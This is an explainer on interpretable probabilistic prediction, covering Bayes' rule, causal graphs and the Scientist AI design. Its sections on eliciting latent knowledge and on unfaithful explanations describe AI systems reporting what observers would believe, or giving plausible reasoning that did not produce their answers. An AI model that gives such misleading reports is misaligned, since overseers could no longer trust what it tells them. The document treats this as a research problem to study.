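# Latent variables and causal graphs for interpretable probabilistic prediction in deep learning

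## What are latent variables, causal graphs and faithful explanations?

Interpretable probabilistic prediction is a branch of machine learning that aims to build systems that give both the probability that a claim is true and the reasons for that probability. The reasons are further claims, usually ones that nobody has observed directly, together with the causal links between them. Most current work concerns neural networks, the technology behind chatbots and image recognition. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a body of data. Such networks can predict very well, but the weights are not labelled, so reading them does not normally show why one output was 0.63 and another 0.17.

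Two older bodies of theory provide terms for the reasons missing from a neural network's prediction. Bayesian statistics treats an unobserved fact as a variable with a probability, and has rules for revising that probability as evidence comes in. Causal modelling uses diagrams to show which facts bring about which others. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest current attempt to build both into a neural network, the Scientist AI, designed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his research organisation LawZero. The hope is that it will give answers such as "63 per cent, because a fairly reliable source reported it and no trial has tested it yet". Such an explanation may be sensible and still have nothing to do with how the network arrived at 63 per cent. Solving that problem is harder than making the prediction.

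### Probability as degree of belief

A probability, in the sense that matters here, measures how strongly someone believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1. It needs no repeatable experiment: one can be 80 per cent confident of a single fact. Philosophers call such a number a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two norms that most Bayesians accept. Credences should obey the laws of probability, so that none is negative and the credences in a complete set of exclusive alternatives sum to 1. And when evidence arrives, one should drop the possibilities that it rules out to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. Bayes' rule turns this rescaling into a formula. For a hypothesis X and a piece of evidence A,

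P(X | A) = P(A | X) × P(X) / P(A),

where the bar means "given". P(X) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(X | A) is the posterior, its probability once one has taken the evidence into account.

Suppose the claim X, "compound C lowers blood pressure", has a prior probability of 0.30, perhaps because about three in ten compounds of this kind work. A source, say a pharmacologist writing in a journal, then asserts X. The pharmacologist would do so with probability 0.8 if X were true and 0.2 if it were false. Among 1,000 such compounds, the source would make the claim for 240 of the 300 that work and 140 of the 700 that do not. So 240 of the 380 assertions would be correct, and one assertion raises the probability of X from 0.30 to 240/380, or about 0.63.

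Now someone plans a trial of C. It will succeed with probability 0.7 if X is true and 0.1 if X is false. How likely is success? Nobody knows whether X is true, so the calculation has to run through both cases and weight each by its probability:

0.63 × 0.7 + 0.37 × 0.1 ≈ 0.48.

This step is marginalisation, which means averaging a prediction over the possible values of an unknown variable, weighted by their probabilities. The unknown variable here, X, is a latent variable, which means that we can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what we can observe. We can read the assertion and will see the trial's result, but we can only infer from such evidence whether C works. Psychologists' questionnaires also involve latent variables. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which people who rate "Study animal behavior" highly tend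 to rate "Conduct biological research" highly too, because both answers are caused by a single interest that the questionnaire doesn't measure.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. The graph for compound C has three variables: X (the compound works), A (the source asserts that it does) and T (the trial succeeds). One arrow runs from X to A, because the facts influence what the pharmacologist writes, and another runs from X to T. No arrow joins A and T, but they are correlated because they share a cause, X. Learning of the assertion raises the probability that the trial succeeds from 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.28 to 0.48. If we already knew that X was true, that probability would be 0.7 with or without the assertion.

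*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) stresses that the assumptions of a causal graph lie mainly in its missing arrows. Including an arrow only allows for an influence, which might be tiny, whereas leaving one out assumes there is none. The missing arrow from A to T therefore assumes that the pharmacologist's article has no direct effect on the trial. If the article attracted money for a larger and more careful study, that assumption would be false and the 0.48 would be wrong.

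A structural causal model adds an equation to the graph for each variable. The equation fixes the variable's value from its parents (the variables with arrows pointing into it) and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. For compound C, each noise term is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. X is true if its number falls below 0.30. The source asserts X if its number falls below 0.8 when X is true, or below 0.2 when X is false. The trial's equation has the same form, with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.1. These three equations reproduce every probability given so far. They also determine what would happen if somebody intervened, which the probabilities alone do not.

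An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, and the usual notation for it is do(x). Pearl's recipe is to delete the variable's own equation, put the constant in its place and keep all the other equations as they were. Imagine that the manufacturer pays the pharmacologist to assert X whatever the facts are. The equation for A goes, and A = 1 replaces it. The assertion now carries no information about the compound, so X stays at 0.30 and the trial's chance of success stays at 0.28:

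P(T | A = 1) ≈ 0.48, but P(T | do(A = 1)) = 0.28.

An honest assertion A is evidence about its cause X, but an assertion someone was paid to make is not, because the payment removes the arrow from X to A. We cannot draw this distinction from joint probabilities alone. In Pearl's example, a doctor cannot work out from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptom would cure the disease.

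The trial is also an intervention, but on a different variable, who takes the drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a drug for hypertension. Ordinarily, education and health insurance influence who takes such a drug, and people with good insurance may have lower blood pressure for reasons unrelated to the drug. Assigning each patient to the drug or a placebo by coin flip removes the influence of education and insurance on who takes it.

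### Why exact averaging breaks down

With one latent variable, the average had two terms. A realistic model would have more variables, such as whether the pharmacologist has a financial interest, whether the trial's monitors worked, and whether a chemically similar compound failed last year. A set of n true-or-false variables has 2^n joint states, so ten variables have 1,024, thirty have over a billion, and three hundred have about 2 × 10^90. The denominator P(A) in Bayes' rule is a sum over all these states. For many models, according to *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021), it has no closed form or takes exponential time to compute. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) covers models small or regular enough for exact answers, either by listing every case or by dynamic programming, which reuses partial sums, but open-ended claims about the world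 lack such regularity.

Statisticians therefore approximate the posterior, and the review *Variational Inference* (2016) compares the two usual ways of doing so. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of sample states, with likelier states appearing more often, and averages over them. Variational inference chooses a simpler family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the true posterior. A popular choice of family treats all the latent variables as independent of one another. *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions* (Zhong, Mukherjee and Sen, 2025) shows that this choice is suboptimal for a well-known model of networks whose members belong to several groups at once. In the drug example, "the compound works" and "the source has a financial interest" are rival explanations of the same assertion, so evidence for one should lower the probability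 of the other. An approximation that treats them as independent can't represent this dependence.

These methods ordinarily start from scratch with each new query. Amortised inference instead trains a network in advance to output approximate posteriors directly. For compound C, a programmer could draw a million imaginary cases from the three equations, give the network only whether the source made an assertion, and penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value of X. The average penalty is lowest when the network outputs 0.63 where there was an assertion and about 0.10 where there was none. These are the posteriors, and the network has learned them without anybody applying Bayes' rule case by case. Training is much less simple outside a simulation, because the true values of latent variables are unknown. Once trained, the network answers each query in a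 single pass, but nothing guarantees that its output equals the exact posterior or that its outputs are consistent with each other.

### Accuracy, calibration, coherence and faithfulness

A network that outputs a probability and an explanation can therefore fail in several ways, and succeeding in one respect is weak evidence that it succeeds in another.

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. If a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, a credence of 0.63 that the compound works is off by 0.37 if it does work and by 0.63 if it does not.

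Calibration is a property of many predictions together. Among all the claims to which a calibrated network assigns a probability of 0.63, about 63 per cent are true. A calibrated network can still be useless. If three in ten compounds in a class work, a network that assigns 0.30 to every compound is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

A model's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology gives an example of incoherence, in which a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If credences are fair prices for bets, this person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The tickets cost $105 together and exactly one pays $100, so the person loses $5 either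 way. Another version of the argument uses accuracy instead of money, so it also applies to neural networks, which don't bet. For any incoherent set of credences, there is another set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Measured by squared error, 0.725 and 0.275 are more accurate than 0.75 and 0.30 whether the claim is true or false, though only by about 0.001.

Incoherence therefore always involves a mistake, but coherence guarantees little. Someone who started with a prior of 0.05 for compound C would reach 0.17 after the same assertion, which is just as coherent as 0.63. Bayesians disagree about whether anything beyond coherence should constrain a prior.

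Faithfulness concerns the explanation. A faithful explanation describes what actually determined the model's output. A network could score well on accuracy, calibration and coherence and still attach to every answer a paragraph that played no part in producing it. (Causal modellers use "faithfulness" for something unrelated, the assumption that every statistical independence among the variables follows from the shape of the graph.)

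### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, the standard discussion of this point, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and complain that researchers often confuse the two. Their clearest example is a system with an extra component, trained on human-written explanations, that writes an explanation of each decision. The component learns to write what a person would say, but its training does not tie that text to the decision it is supposed to explain. Chatbots' written reasoning may similarly not reflect how they reach their answers.

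An explanation can even be factually correct without describing how the model reached its prediction. Suppose that a network gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that the drug lisinopril lowers blood pressure, and explains that lisinopril blocks an enzyme that helps make a hormone that narrows blood vessels. This is correct pharmacology. But suppose the network actually relied on the drug's name, because its training data contained many blood-pressure drugs ending in "-pril". An experimenter could discover this by changing the input. If the drug is given an invented name and the description of the enzyme is kept, the output falls to 0.3. If the original name is kept and the description is deleted, the output stays at 0.9. A pharmacologist who read only the explanation would approve of it, and would have no warning that the network might also give a high probability to the claim for a worthless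 compound with a name ending in "-pril".

Jacovi and Goldberg give a higher-stakes example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

Asking people whether an explanation is good therefore doesn't measure its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanation doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlighting than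 without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of models whose designers call them "inherently interpretable". They treat the label as a claim that someone must verify with the same tests that apply to any other explanation. Many researchers had considered attention, the part of a language model that weights some input words above others, inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on whether the weights explain the output. The need for verification applies directly to designs like the Scientist AI, which are meant to provide explanations by construction.

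Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, but do not endorse them. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Taken literally, this is false, because a program that applies Bayes' rule to compound C and a program that looks up 0.63 in a table reach the same output by different routes. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike if and only if its reasoning about them is similar, so an explanation is suspect if it changes when a trivial edit leaves the decision the same. The third is that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. This assumption justifies erasure tests, in which the experimenter deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. Independence is a strong assumption, but the idea behind erasure is sound,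 and the renaming of lisinopril relied on that idea. An explanation of an output is a causal claim about the network, and establishing it requires changing the input or the inside of the network and observing the effect, however many answers already have explanations that match them.

Even good tests will seldom give a clear yes or no on whether an explanation is faithful. An explanation is much shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and a determined critic will nearly always find some input where the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. For example, the enzyme explanation might be quite faithful for drugs whose names weren't in the network's training data, but worthless for any drug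 whose name ends in "-pril".

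## How can a sentence be treated as an unobserved variable?

In the example of compound C, X stood for the sentence "compound C lowers blood pressure". For the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues begin with a vast collection of sentences and give each one a statement-variable, which equals 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Each variable therefore has a name from the start. Most latent variable models don't start from sentences. A psychologist who infers a hidden trait from a questionnaire, for example, first finds a quantity that accounts for the answers and then names it. Statement-variables don't all need examples in advance. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) expects a network to handle sentences that never occurred in its training data, because their words occurred in other sentences.

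Naming a variable with a sentence does not guarantee that the variable represents what the sentence means. For example, for the variable named "C lowers blood pressure", the network might compute whether pharmacologists would say that C lowers blood pressure, rather than whether it does. Much of the design is meant to prevent this.

### Which sentences qualify

A sentence is a valid statement if it asserts a property of the world that is either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a valid statement, even though nobody knows yet whether it is true. Mathematical propositions and claims about a program's output are also valid statements. Statements can be combined with "not" and "and", so a query can be for the probability of one statement given a long conjunction of others. An example is the probability that C lowers blood pressure, given that a pharmacologist has said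 so and that no trial has tested it.

"Hello!" is neither true nor false because it asserts nothing, so Bengio and colleagues attribute it to a speaker. "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is either true or false. "Red is the best color" is phrased as a fact but expresses a taste, and they rewrite it as either "Yoshua prefers red to other colors" or "Yoshua said 'Red is the best color'". Only the second is safe to record from a transcript, since people sometimes say such things to be polite or to annoy someone. The preference is a guess about the speaker's mind, so it should be treated as a latent variable.

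Attribution also lets the dataset include moral arguments without settling whether moral claims can be true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be, but they can all agree that a particular person said it. However, the accuracy claims for the design cover only statements with a determinate truth value, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise that the system would converge on moral truths, if there are any.

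Vagueness is a more ordinary problem. "Compound C lowers blood pressure" might mean that it causes any measurable fall, or a fall large enough to prevent strokes. Suppose that, given the evidence, the weaker reading has a probability of 0.9 and the stronger one 0.4, and the user is equally likely to mean either. The Predictor, the network that gives the probabilities, should then answer 0.65 rather than pick the weaker reading and answer 0.9. Bengio and colleagues call this property semantic coverage, meaning that the answer must reflect doubt about what the sentence means.

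### From text to records

Text from journals and the web mixes claims, greetings, jokes and data. Epistemic contextualisation turns this mixture into valid statements, all of them true, by attributing each claim to its source. This works even if the corpus contains many falsehoods. For example, "a pharmacologist wrote in this journal on 3 March that C lowers blood pressure" is true even if C does not lower blood pressure.

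The pipeline must mark each record it extracts as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a computation that somebody has run, or a proven statement. A communication act is the event that a named agent uttered something. For example, if a journal article about compound C comes with raw readings from blood-pressure monitors, those readings could count as factual observations, and so could the average that a program computed from them. The article's sentence "C lowers blood pressure" is a communication act, and its record includes metadata on who wrote it and where and when it appeared. Communication act is the default category, and Bengio puts even the claims in scientific papers there, alongside tweets.

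This default makes sense because training conditions on the dataset, so every record in it has probability 1 from then on. If the pipeline files a false claim as a factual observation, no later evidence can lower the claim's probability, and the posterior has to fit everything else around the error. Other evidence can still count against the claim if it is filed as a communication act. Bengio and colleagues accept that rare errors will occur and propose data-quality checks and more abstention in high-stakes uses. Their example of a verified fact, "The Earth orbits the Sun", is a conclusion that astronomers drew from many instrument readings, rather than a reading itself or a theorem. The pipeline's designers may give some scientific statements factual status, so somebody has to decide which conclusions are beyond doubt.

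In many subjects, such as history and politics, the training data would contain few or no factual observations and consist almost entirely of things people said. A network that only saw "someone said x" in those subjects might never learn how to treat a bare x. The design therefore requires that whenever a communication act asserts x, the latent variables that explain it include x itself. The Explainer, the component that proposes latent variables, can add others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had already described x as one latent cause of "someone wrote x", alongside causes such as the author's intentions, which the system would have to discover for itself. Under this rule, when the network trains on a pharmacologist's endorsement of C, it must also give a probability that C works, and the training signal from the observed endorsement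 adjusts that probability. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio stressed that the rule commits the network to giving the claim a probability, not to accepting it as true.

After training, a user can ask, in nearly the same words, how likely a claim is to be true or how likely a person is to endorse it. Once one pharmacologist has endorsed C, the probability that C works is 0.63. The probability that a second pharmacologist of the same reliability, working independently, will also endorse it is 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.2, or about 0.58. The two probabilities are close here, but they would be far apart for a popular myth. Bengio complains that ordinary language models answer only the question about what a person would say.

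All of this is still a specification, since Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation has to achieve but give no algorithm for it. When 80,000 Hours suggested training a rough first version of the system, Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan.

### Why the network has to explain what people say

Suppose a second article also endorses compound C, and its author has the same probabilities as the first of endorsing a compound that works (0.8) and one that does not (0.2). If she reached her view independently, both authors would endorse 0.8 × 0.8 × 300 = 192 compounds that work and 0.2 × 0.2 × 700 = 28 that do not, out of 1,000 such compounds. The probability that C works rises from 0.63 to 192/220, or about 0.87.

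Now suppose that the second author read the first article and repeated its claim. She would then have endorsed C whenever the first author did, whether or not C works. Both authors would endorse 240 compounds that work and 140 that do not, the same numbers as for the first author alone, so the probability stays at 0.63. The two cases can produce the same pair of sentences and differ only in why the second author wrote hers.

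A system that does not know which case it faces can treat copying as another latent variable. Give it a prior of 0.5, independent of whether C works. The probability that both authors endorse C then splits into four parts:

| | C works | C does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Second author independent | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.096 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.014 |
| Second author copied | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.120 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.070 |

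The parts sum to 0.300. The cases where C works account for 0.216 of this total, so the probability that C works is 0.216/0.300, or 0.72, which is between the two earlier answers. The probability of copying also rises from 0.50 to 0.190/0.300, or 0.63. Agreement is some evidence of copying because copies always agree with the original, while independent authors often don't agree.

Facts unrelated to pharmacology can now change the probability that a drug works. If submission dates show that neither author could have seen the other's article, copying is ruled out and the probability that C works is 0.87. If the second article reproduces a misprint from the first, and such a misprint is 20 times more likely under copying, the probability of copying rises to 0.97 and the probability that C works falls back to 0.64. The records therefore need metadata, and a system that only counts endorsements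 can be badly wrong. Ten independent endorsements would raise the probability that C works above 0.99999, but ten copies of one endorsement would leave it at 0.63.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio gives the example of the claim that the Earth is flat. Many people can repeat this claim without making it more probable, provided that the system finds a better explanation for why they repeat it. In this case, the better explanation is that they form a group with shared false beliefs, which also fits everything else known about the planet.

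The calculation for compound C worked because the reliabilities and the prior for copying were known. A trained network has to learn these from data, and in many subjects the data are mostly more statements from people.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this difficulty and gave its standard example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault while its designers watch through a camera. If a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, everyone who looks at the footage will still see a diamond, but the AI's internal model of the vault could register the theft. The designers want a component that answers "is the diamond still there?" from that internal model, but they can train it only on cases where people know the answer. A component that reports the state of the vault would do as well in training as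 one that predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and reports that. The two would give different answers only when something fools the person, which is when the designers need the answer.

The same thing can happen with compound C. A network might learn "C lowers blood pressure" as a variable for whether C works, or for whether pharmacologists who had read the literature would endorse C. The second variable also explains why several articles make the same claim, and it would give sensible answers about nearly every drug in the training data. It gives wrong answers where the profession is wrong, and the data would correct them only if some factual observation contradicted the profession.

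### The search for truth inside language models

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for the missing answer inside existing models. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) as input, without labels showing which statements were true. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one for each possible answer. Because exactly one statement in each pair is true, they required the probe's two probabilities to sum to about 1 without both settling near 0.5. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

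Many other things have the same structure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that for any division of the questions into two groups, however irrelevant, some probe satisfies the requirement perfectly even though its output depends only on which group a question belongs to. Their experiments confirmed the problem. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each question, probes sorted the questions by that word, and when they added the opinion of a character called Alice, probes picked up her opinion. The second experiment shows the same problem that worried Christiano and his co-authors, which is confusing what somebody says with what is true.

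Later studies mostly trained their probes on labelled statements, which made it easier to show that models represent something related to truth but abandoned the original aim of working without human answers. In *Truth Is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, and identified a two-dimensional pattern that handles both. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) investigated why learning to predict text would produce such a pattern, using a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network design behind current language models. A direction separating true from false statements appeared when true statements tended to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, because recognising which kind of text it was processing helped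 the network predict what came next.

This is close to judging a source by its record, and it suggests how a truth-like signal could form without anyone training for it. But the signal depends on true and false statements appearing in different sources, and a single mistake in a respected textbook breaks that pattern. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that their own design still did not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a network may encode beliefs that no sentence of its output expresses.

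### The assumptions behind the Scientist AI's answer

The Scientist AI has a separate variable for the truth of each claim from the start of training, rather than searching for truth in a network that has already been trained. The hope is that this variable will come to represent whether the claim is actually true.

Part of the case for the bet is that the latent variable and the communication act share the same words. "C lowers blood pressure" names the latent variable and is also the content of the pharmacologist's communication act. Bengio and colleagues expect one shared representation of those words to be the most efficient thing for the network to learn. The shared wording makes it possible to ask about the latent variable in plain language, but it does not settle how the network understands the question. They concede that skill with language alone does not guarantee the intended meaning.

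They then assume that, with enough data, the causal models with the highest posterior probability will typically give facts a central explanatory role, an assumption they call factual latent dominance. Facts usually lie upstream of beliefs, and beliefs upstream of statements, so one fact can explain many statements that would otherwise need separate explanations. For example, suppose that ten pharmacologists all endorse Compound C. A model that treats the endorsements as unrelated events, each with probability 0.38, gives the ten together a probability of about 0.00006. A model in which all ten endorsements depend on whether C works gives 0.3 × 0.8^10 + 0.7 × 0.2^10, or about 0.032, which is about 500 times higher.

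But if all ten copied one article, the probability of ten endorsements is 0.38, about twelve times higher again. A shared fact explains the endorsements much better than coincidence does, but not necessarily better than other common causes, such as a textbook, a fashion in the field or a drug company's press office. Which explanation is most probable depends on the priors and on other evidence, like the misprint.

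They call the constraint from this other evidence semantic anchoring. A factual latent has to fit paraphrases and translations of the claim, statements that follow from it or contradict it, measurements, and what people say in different times and places. A variable with a hidden, divergent meaning would take longer to describe and would fit some of this evidence worse. In effect, anchoring replaces the single consistency requirement of Burns and colleagues with many linked ones. These would rule out a latent that tracks an irrelevant word at the end of a question, since the word has no implications and no translation that matters. A latent that tracks "what informed pharmacologists would conclude" is much harder to exclude, because it stays consistent across translations and informed people mostly accept what follows from their views. Measurements could expose the difference, for instance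 if raw trial readings contradict the profession. Anchoring should therefore be strongest in subjects with many measurements and weakest where the record consists almost entirely of what people say.

Bengio and colleagues present factual latent dominance and adequate semantics as premises to test in any real implementation, and report no experiments on either. They suggest comparing a network's answers about a claim with its answers about people asserting that claim, checking that paraphrases and translations receive the same probability, and testing topics where the training data contained mostly communication acts. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that preventing drift in the meaning of the latent variables might prove hard. He had arguments against such drift but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested checking the meanings against those of an ordinary language model. That check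 would catch an idiosyncratic meaning, but it would be much less likely to catch a variable that had come to mean "what people would say", because ordinary language models are trained to predict that.

In the talk, Bengio also argues that safety may not require a full solution. If the Predictor is used as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown", an "unknown" might conceal something the network could have worked out, but he argues that a confident "true" would be reliable with enough data and computation. When a claim is uncertain, the user can ask about its posterior probability. After one endorsement, whether C works is still an open question, but the statement "the posterior probability that C works is between 0.60 and 0.65" is true. An operator could then block any action unless the system is confident that the probability of harm is low. This argument still assumes that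 the network interprets the sentence as intended. If "C works" has come to mean "pharmacologists would endorse C", the range might be correct for the probability of endorsement rather than the probability that C works.

### What happens when correct and incorrect answers compete

The nearest experimental evidence is on the simpler question of whether training on contradictory text favours the correct version at all. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one condition and coherent in the other, where "coherent" means that a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to problems of a given type.

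Researchers usually score such an experiment by checking whether the network gives the correct solution a higher probability than one incorrect solution. Krestnikov shows that this inflates the result. If an error can take ten forms, a network that only reproduces frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.05 to each wrong one, so it passes every comparison without any bias towards correct solutions. He instead added up the probabilities of the correct solution and all the wrong solutions his error generator could produce, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. On this measure the same network scores exactly 50 per cent.

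| Parameters | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against a coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions have a modest advantage over random errors. The usual pairwise score for the same networks is 87.4 per cent. The smaller networks' shares are low because these networks assign some probability to strings that never occurred in training, not because they rate errors as more probable than correct solutions. On a related set of problems with no errors, a network with 3.5 million parameters still gave the correct answers only 64.1 per cent of the probability. When the errors followed a coherent rule, correct solutions had no advantage at any network size. The figures fall slightly below 50 per cent mainly because the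 false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable.

The contrast persisted in networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, where correct answers received about 55 to 57 per cent against random errors and about 50 per cent against a coherent rule. Krestnikov also tried errors that looked varied but followed a learnable pattern, in which the last digit of one number in the problem selected the error from a table. The correct share fell to between 43 and 45 per cent. But in the 474-million-parameter network, the correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer the pattern selected, and Krestnikov could not tell whether the network had moved towards the false system or had only become less confident. The 86-million-parameter networks favoured the correct answer over one coherent rule, giving it 55.6 per cent. That rule corrupted only the first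 multiplication and left the rest of the derivation correct, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

An earlier version of the work argued that training favours correct answers because they are easier to compress. Krestnikov withdrew the claim after finding that the two experiments he had designed to support it measured something else. The withdrawal matters for semantic anchoring, which relies on compression in a loosely similar way to favour true meanings. Bengio and colleagues propose a prior that explicitly favours shorter causal models, whereas Krestnikov was looking for a preference that ordinary training might produce as a side effect.

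His experiments did not test a Bayesian objective with latent variables. His networks only predicted the next piece of text, and they had no named sources or records marked as fact. Nothing in the coherent corpus indicated which system of answers was right, so an ideal Bayesian with no initial preference between the two would also have stayed at 50 per cent. The result does not show that the Scientist AI would fail, but it does show that a false system can be orderly enough for ordinary training to treat it like the truth. The shared errors of a profession are often orderly in this way. When coherent false answers outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the networks preferred the false answer in 72 per cent of pairs, and at 80 to 20 they preferred it in 90 per cent.

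In the Scientist AI, factual observations and explanations of why people say things would have to overcome a majority of false statements. Arithmetic would be a good test of whether they can. An experimenter could attribute correct and incorrect solutions to named sources, add a few executed computations as factual observations, and train with the truth of every solution as a latent variable. The informative queries would be about problems with no executed computation in the data. If the network, queried in factual syntax, gave the majority's false answers to these problems, factual latent dominance would have failed in a subject far easier than medicine.

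## How are fast prediction and explicit reasoning combined?

Once each claim has its own variable, a network can answer a question in two ways. It can output a probability in a single pass, or it can consider unobserved claims that bear on the question, give each a probability and average over them, as in the calculation that gave the trial of compound C a 0.48 chance of success. LawZero wants the Scientist AI to do both with the same network. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and we can detect this without knowing whether C works.

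### From two kinds of thinking to two components

Daniel Kahneman popularised the distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and follows steps that a person can put into words. In 2020, Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio argued in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* that deep learning was mainly good at System 1 thinking. To add System 2 thinking, they suggested networks that reason with a few nameable variables at a time, using causal links that each connect only a few variables.

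The February 2025 paper on the Scientist AI turned this suggestion into a plan with two components. A world model generates theories, each a piece of a causal model, and an inference machine answers questions by approximating an average over the theories. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the division with Go. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large network, because working out what the rules imply is far harder than stating them. A program can also use the rules to generate as many practice games as computing power allows. Similarly, a good world model could generate practice questions for the inference machine, whose accuracy would then depend more on computing power than on the supply of real data.

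An inference machine of limited size would still make mistakes. According to the 2025 paper, the machine's immediate answers would likely resemble System 1 thinking, which is often incoherent, biased and easy to manipulate. For hard questions, the system would therefore spend extra time generating short explanations, arguments or proofs, and use them to refine the probability.

The mid-2026 version of the design has a Predictor and an Explainer. For each query, the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that may help to answer it, and the Predictor supplies every probability, including those of the proposed statements. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, and deny that it is an independent source of truth. If the Explainer proposes "C lowers blood pressure", that is only one more claim for the Predictor to assess, whereas a chatbot that writes the same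 sentence halfway through its reasoning can build on it in everything it writes afterwards.

### One query, step by step

A query consists of a context x and a statement y whose probability the user wants. Let x record the pharmacologist's assertion that C lowers blood pressure and the fact that no trial has tested it yet. Let y be "the trial of C succeeds".

The Predictor can answer at once. Suppose its direct answer, Q(y | x), is 0.60. We can't tell from this number where it came from.

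For the slower answer, the Explainer proposes latent statements. These must include "C lowers blood pressure", because a communication act in the context asserts it. Suppose the Explainer adds "the pharmacologist was paid to endorse C". It can also propose a graph over the statements, which determines how to break their joint probability into simpler conditional probabilities. Here, arrows run from both statements to the pharmacologist's assertion, and another runs from "C lowers blood pressure" to the trial's result.

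To illustrate the second statement, suppose one pharmacologist in ten takes payment and endorses every compound, while the others endorse 7 in 9 of the compounds that work and 1 in 9 of those that don't. Pharmacologists as a group still endorse 80 per cent of the compounds that work and 20 per cent of the rest. Of the 380 endorsements per 1,000 compounds, 100 come from paid pharmacologists, 30 of them correct, and 280 come from unpaid ones, 210 of them correct.

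The system then draws truth values using probabilities from the Predictor. The Predictor gives "the pharmacologist was paid" a probability of 100/380, or 0.26. If the system draws "true", the Predictor gives C a 0.30 chance of working, because a paid endorsement carries no information. If it draws "false", the Predictor gives C a 0.75 chance. The system then draws whether C works, which completes a set of truth values z₁, such as "not paid, and C works". The Predictor answers the original query with z₁ added to the context. Q(y | x, z₁) is 0.7 if C works in that draw and 0.1 if it doesn't.

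Repeating the procedure K times and averaging gives the slower answer:

(1/K) Σₖ Q(y | x, zₖ), with k running from 1 to K.

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses an average over random draws to approximate the exact average over every possibility. Bengio and colleagues describe it in words, and they write Q(y | x) for the final prediction whether it was made directly or by averaging. To distinguish the two, this section calls them the direct answer and the averaged answer.

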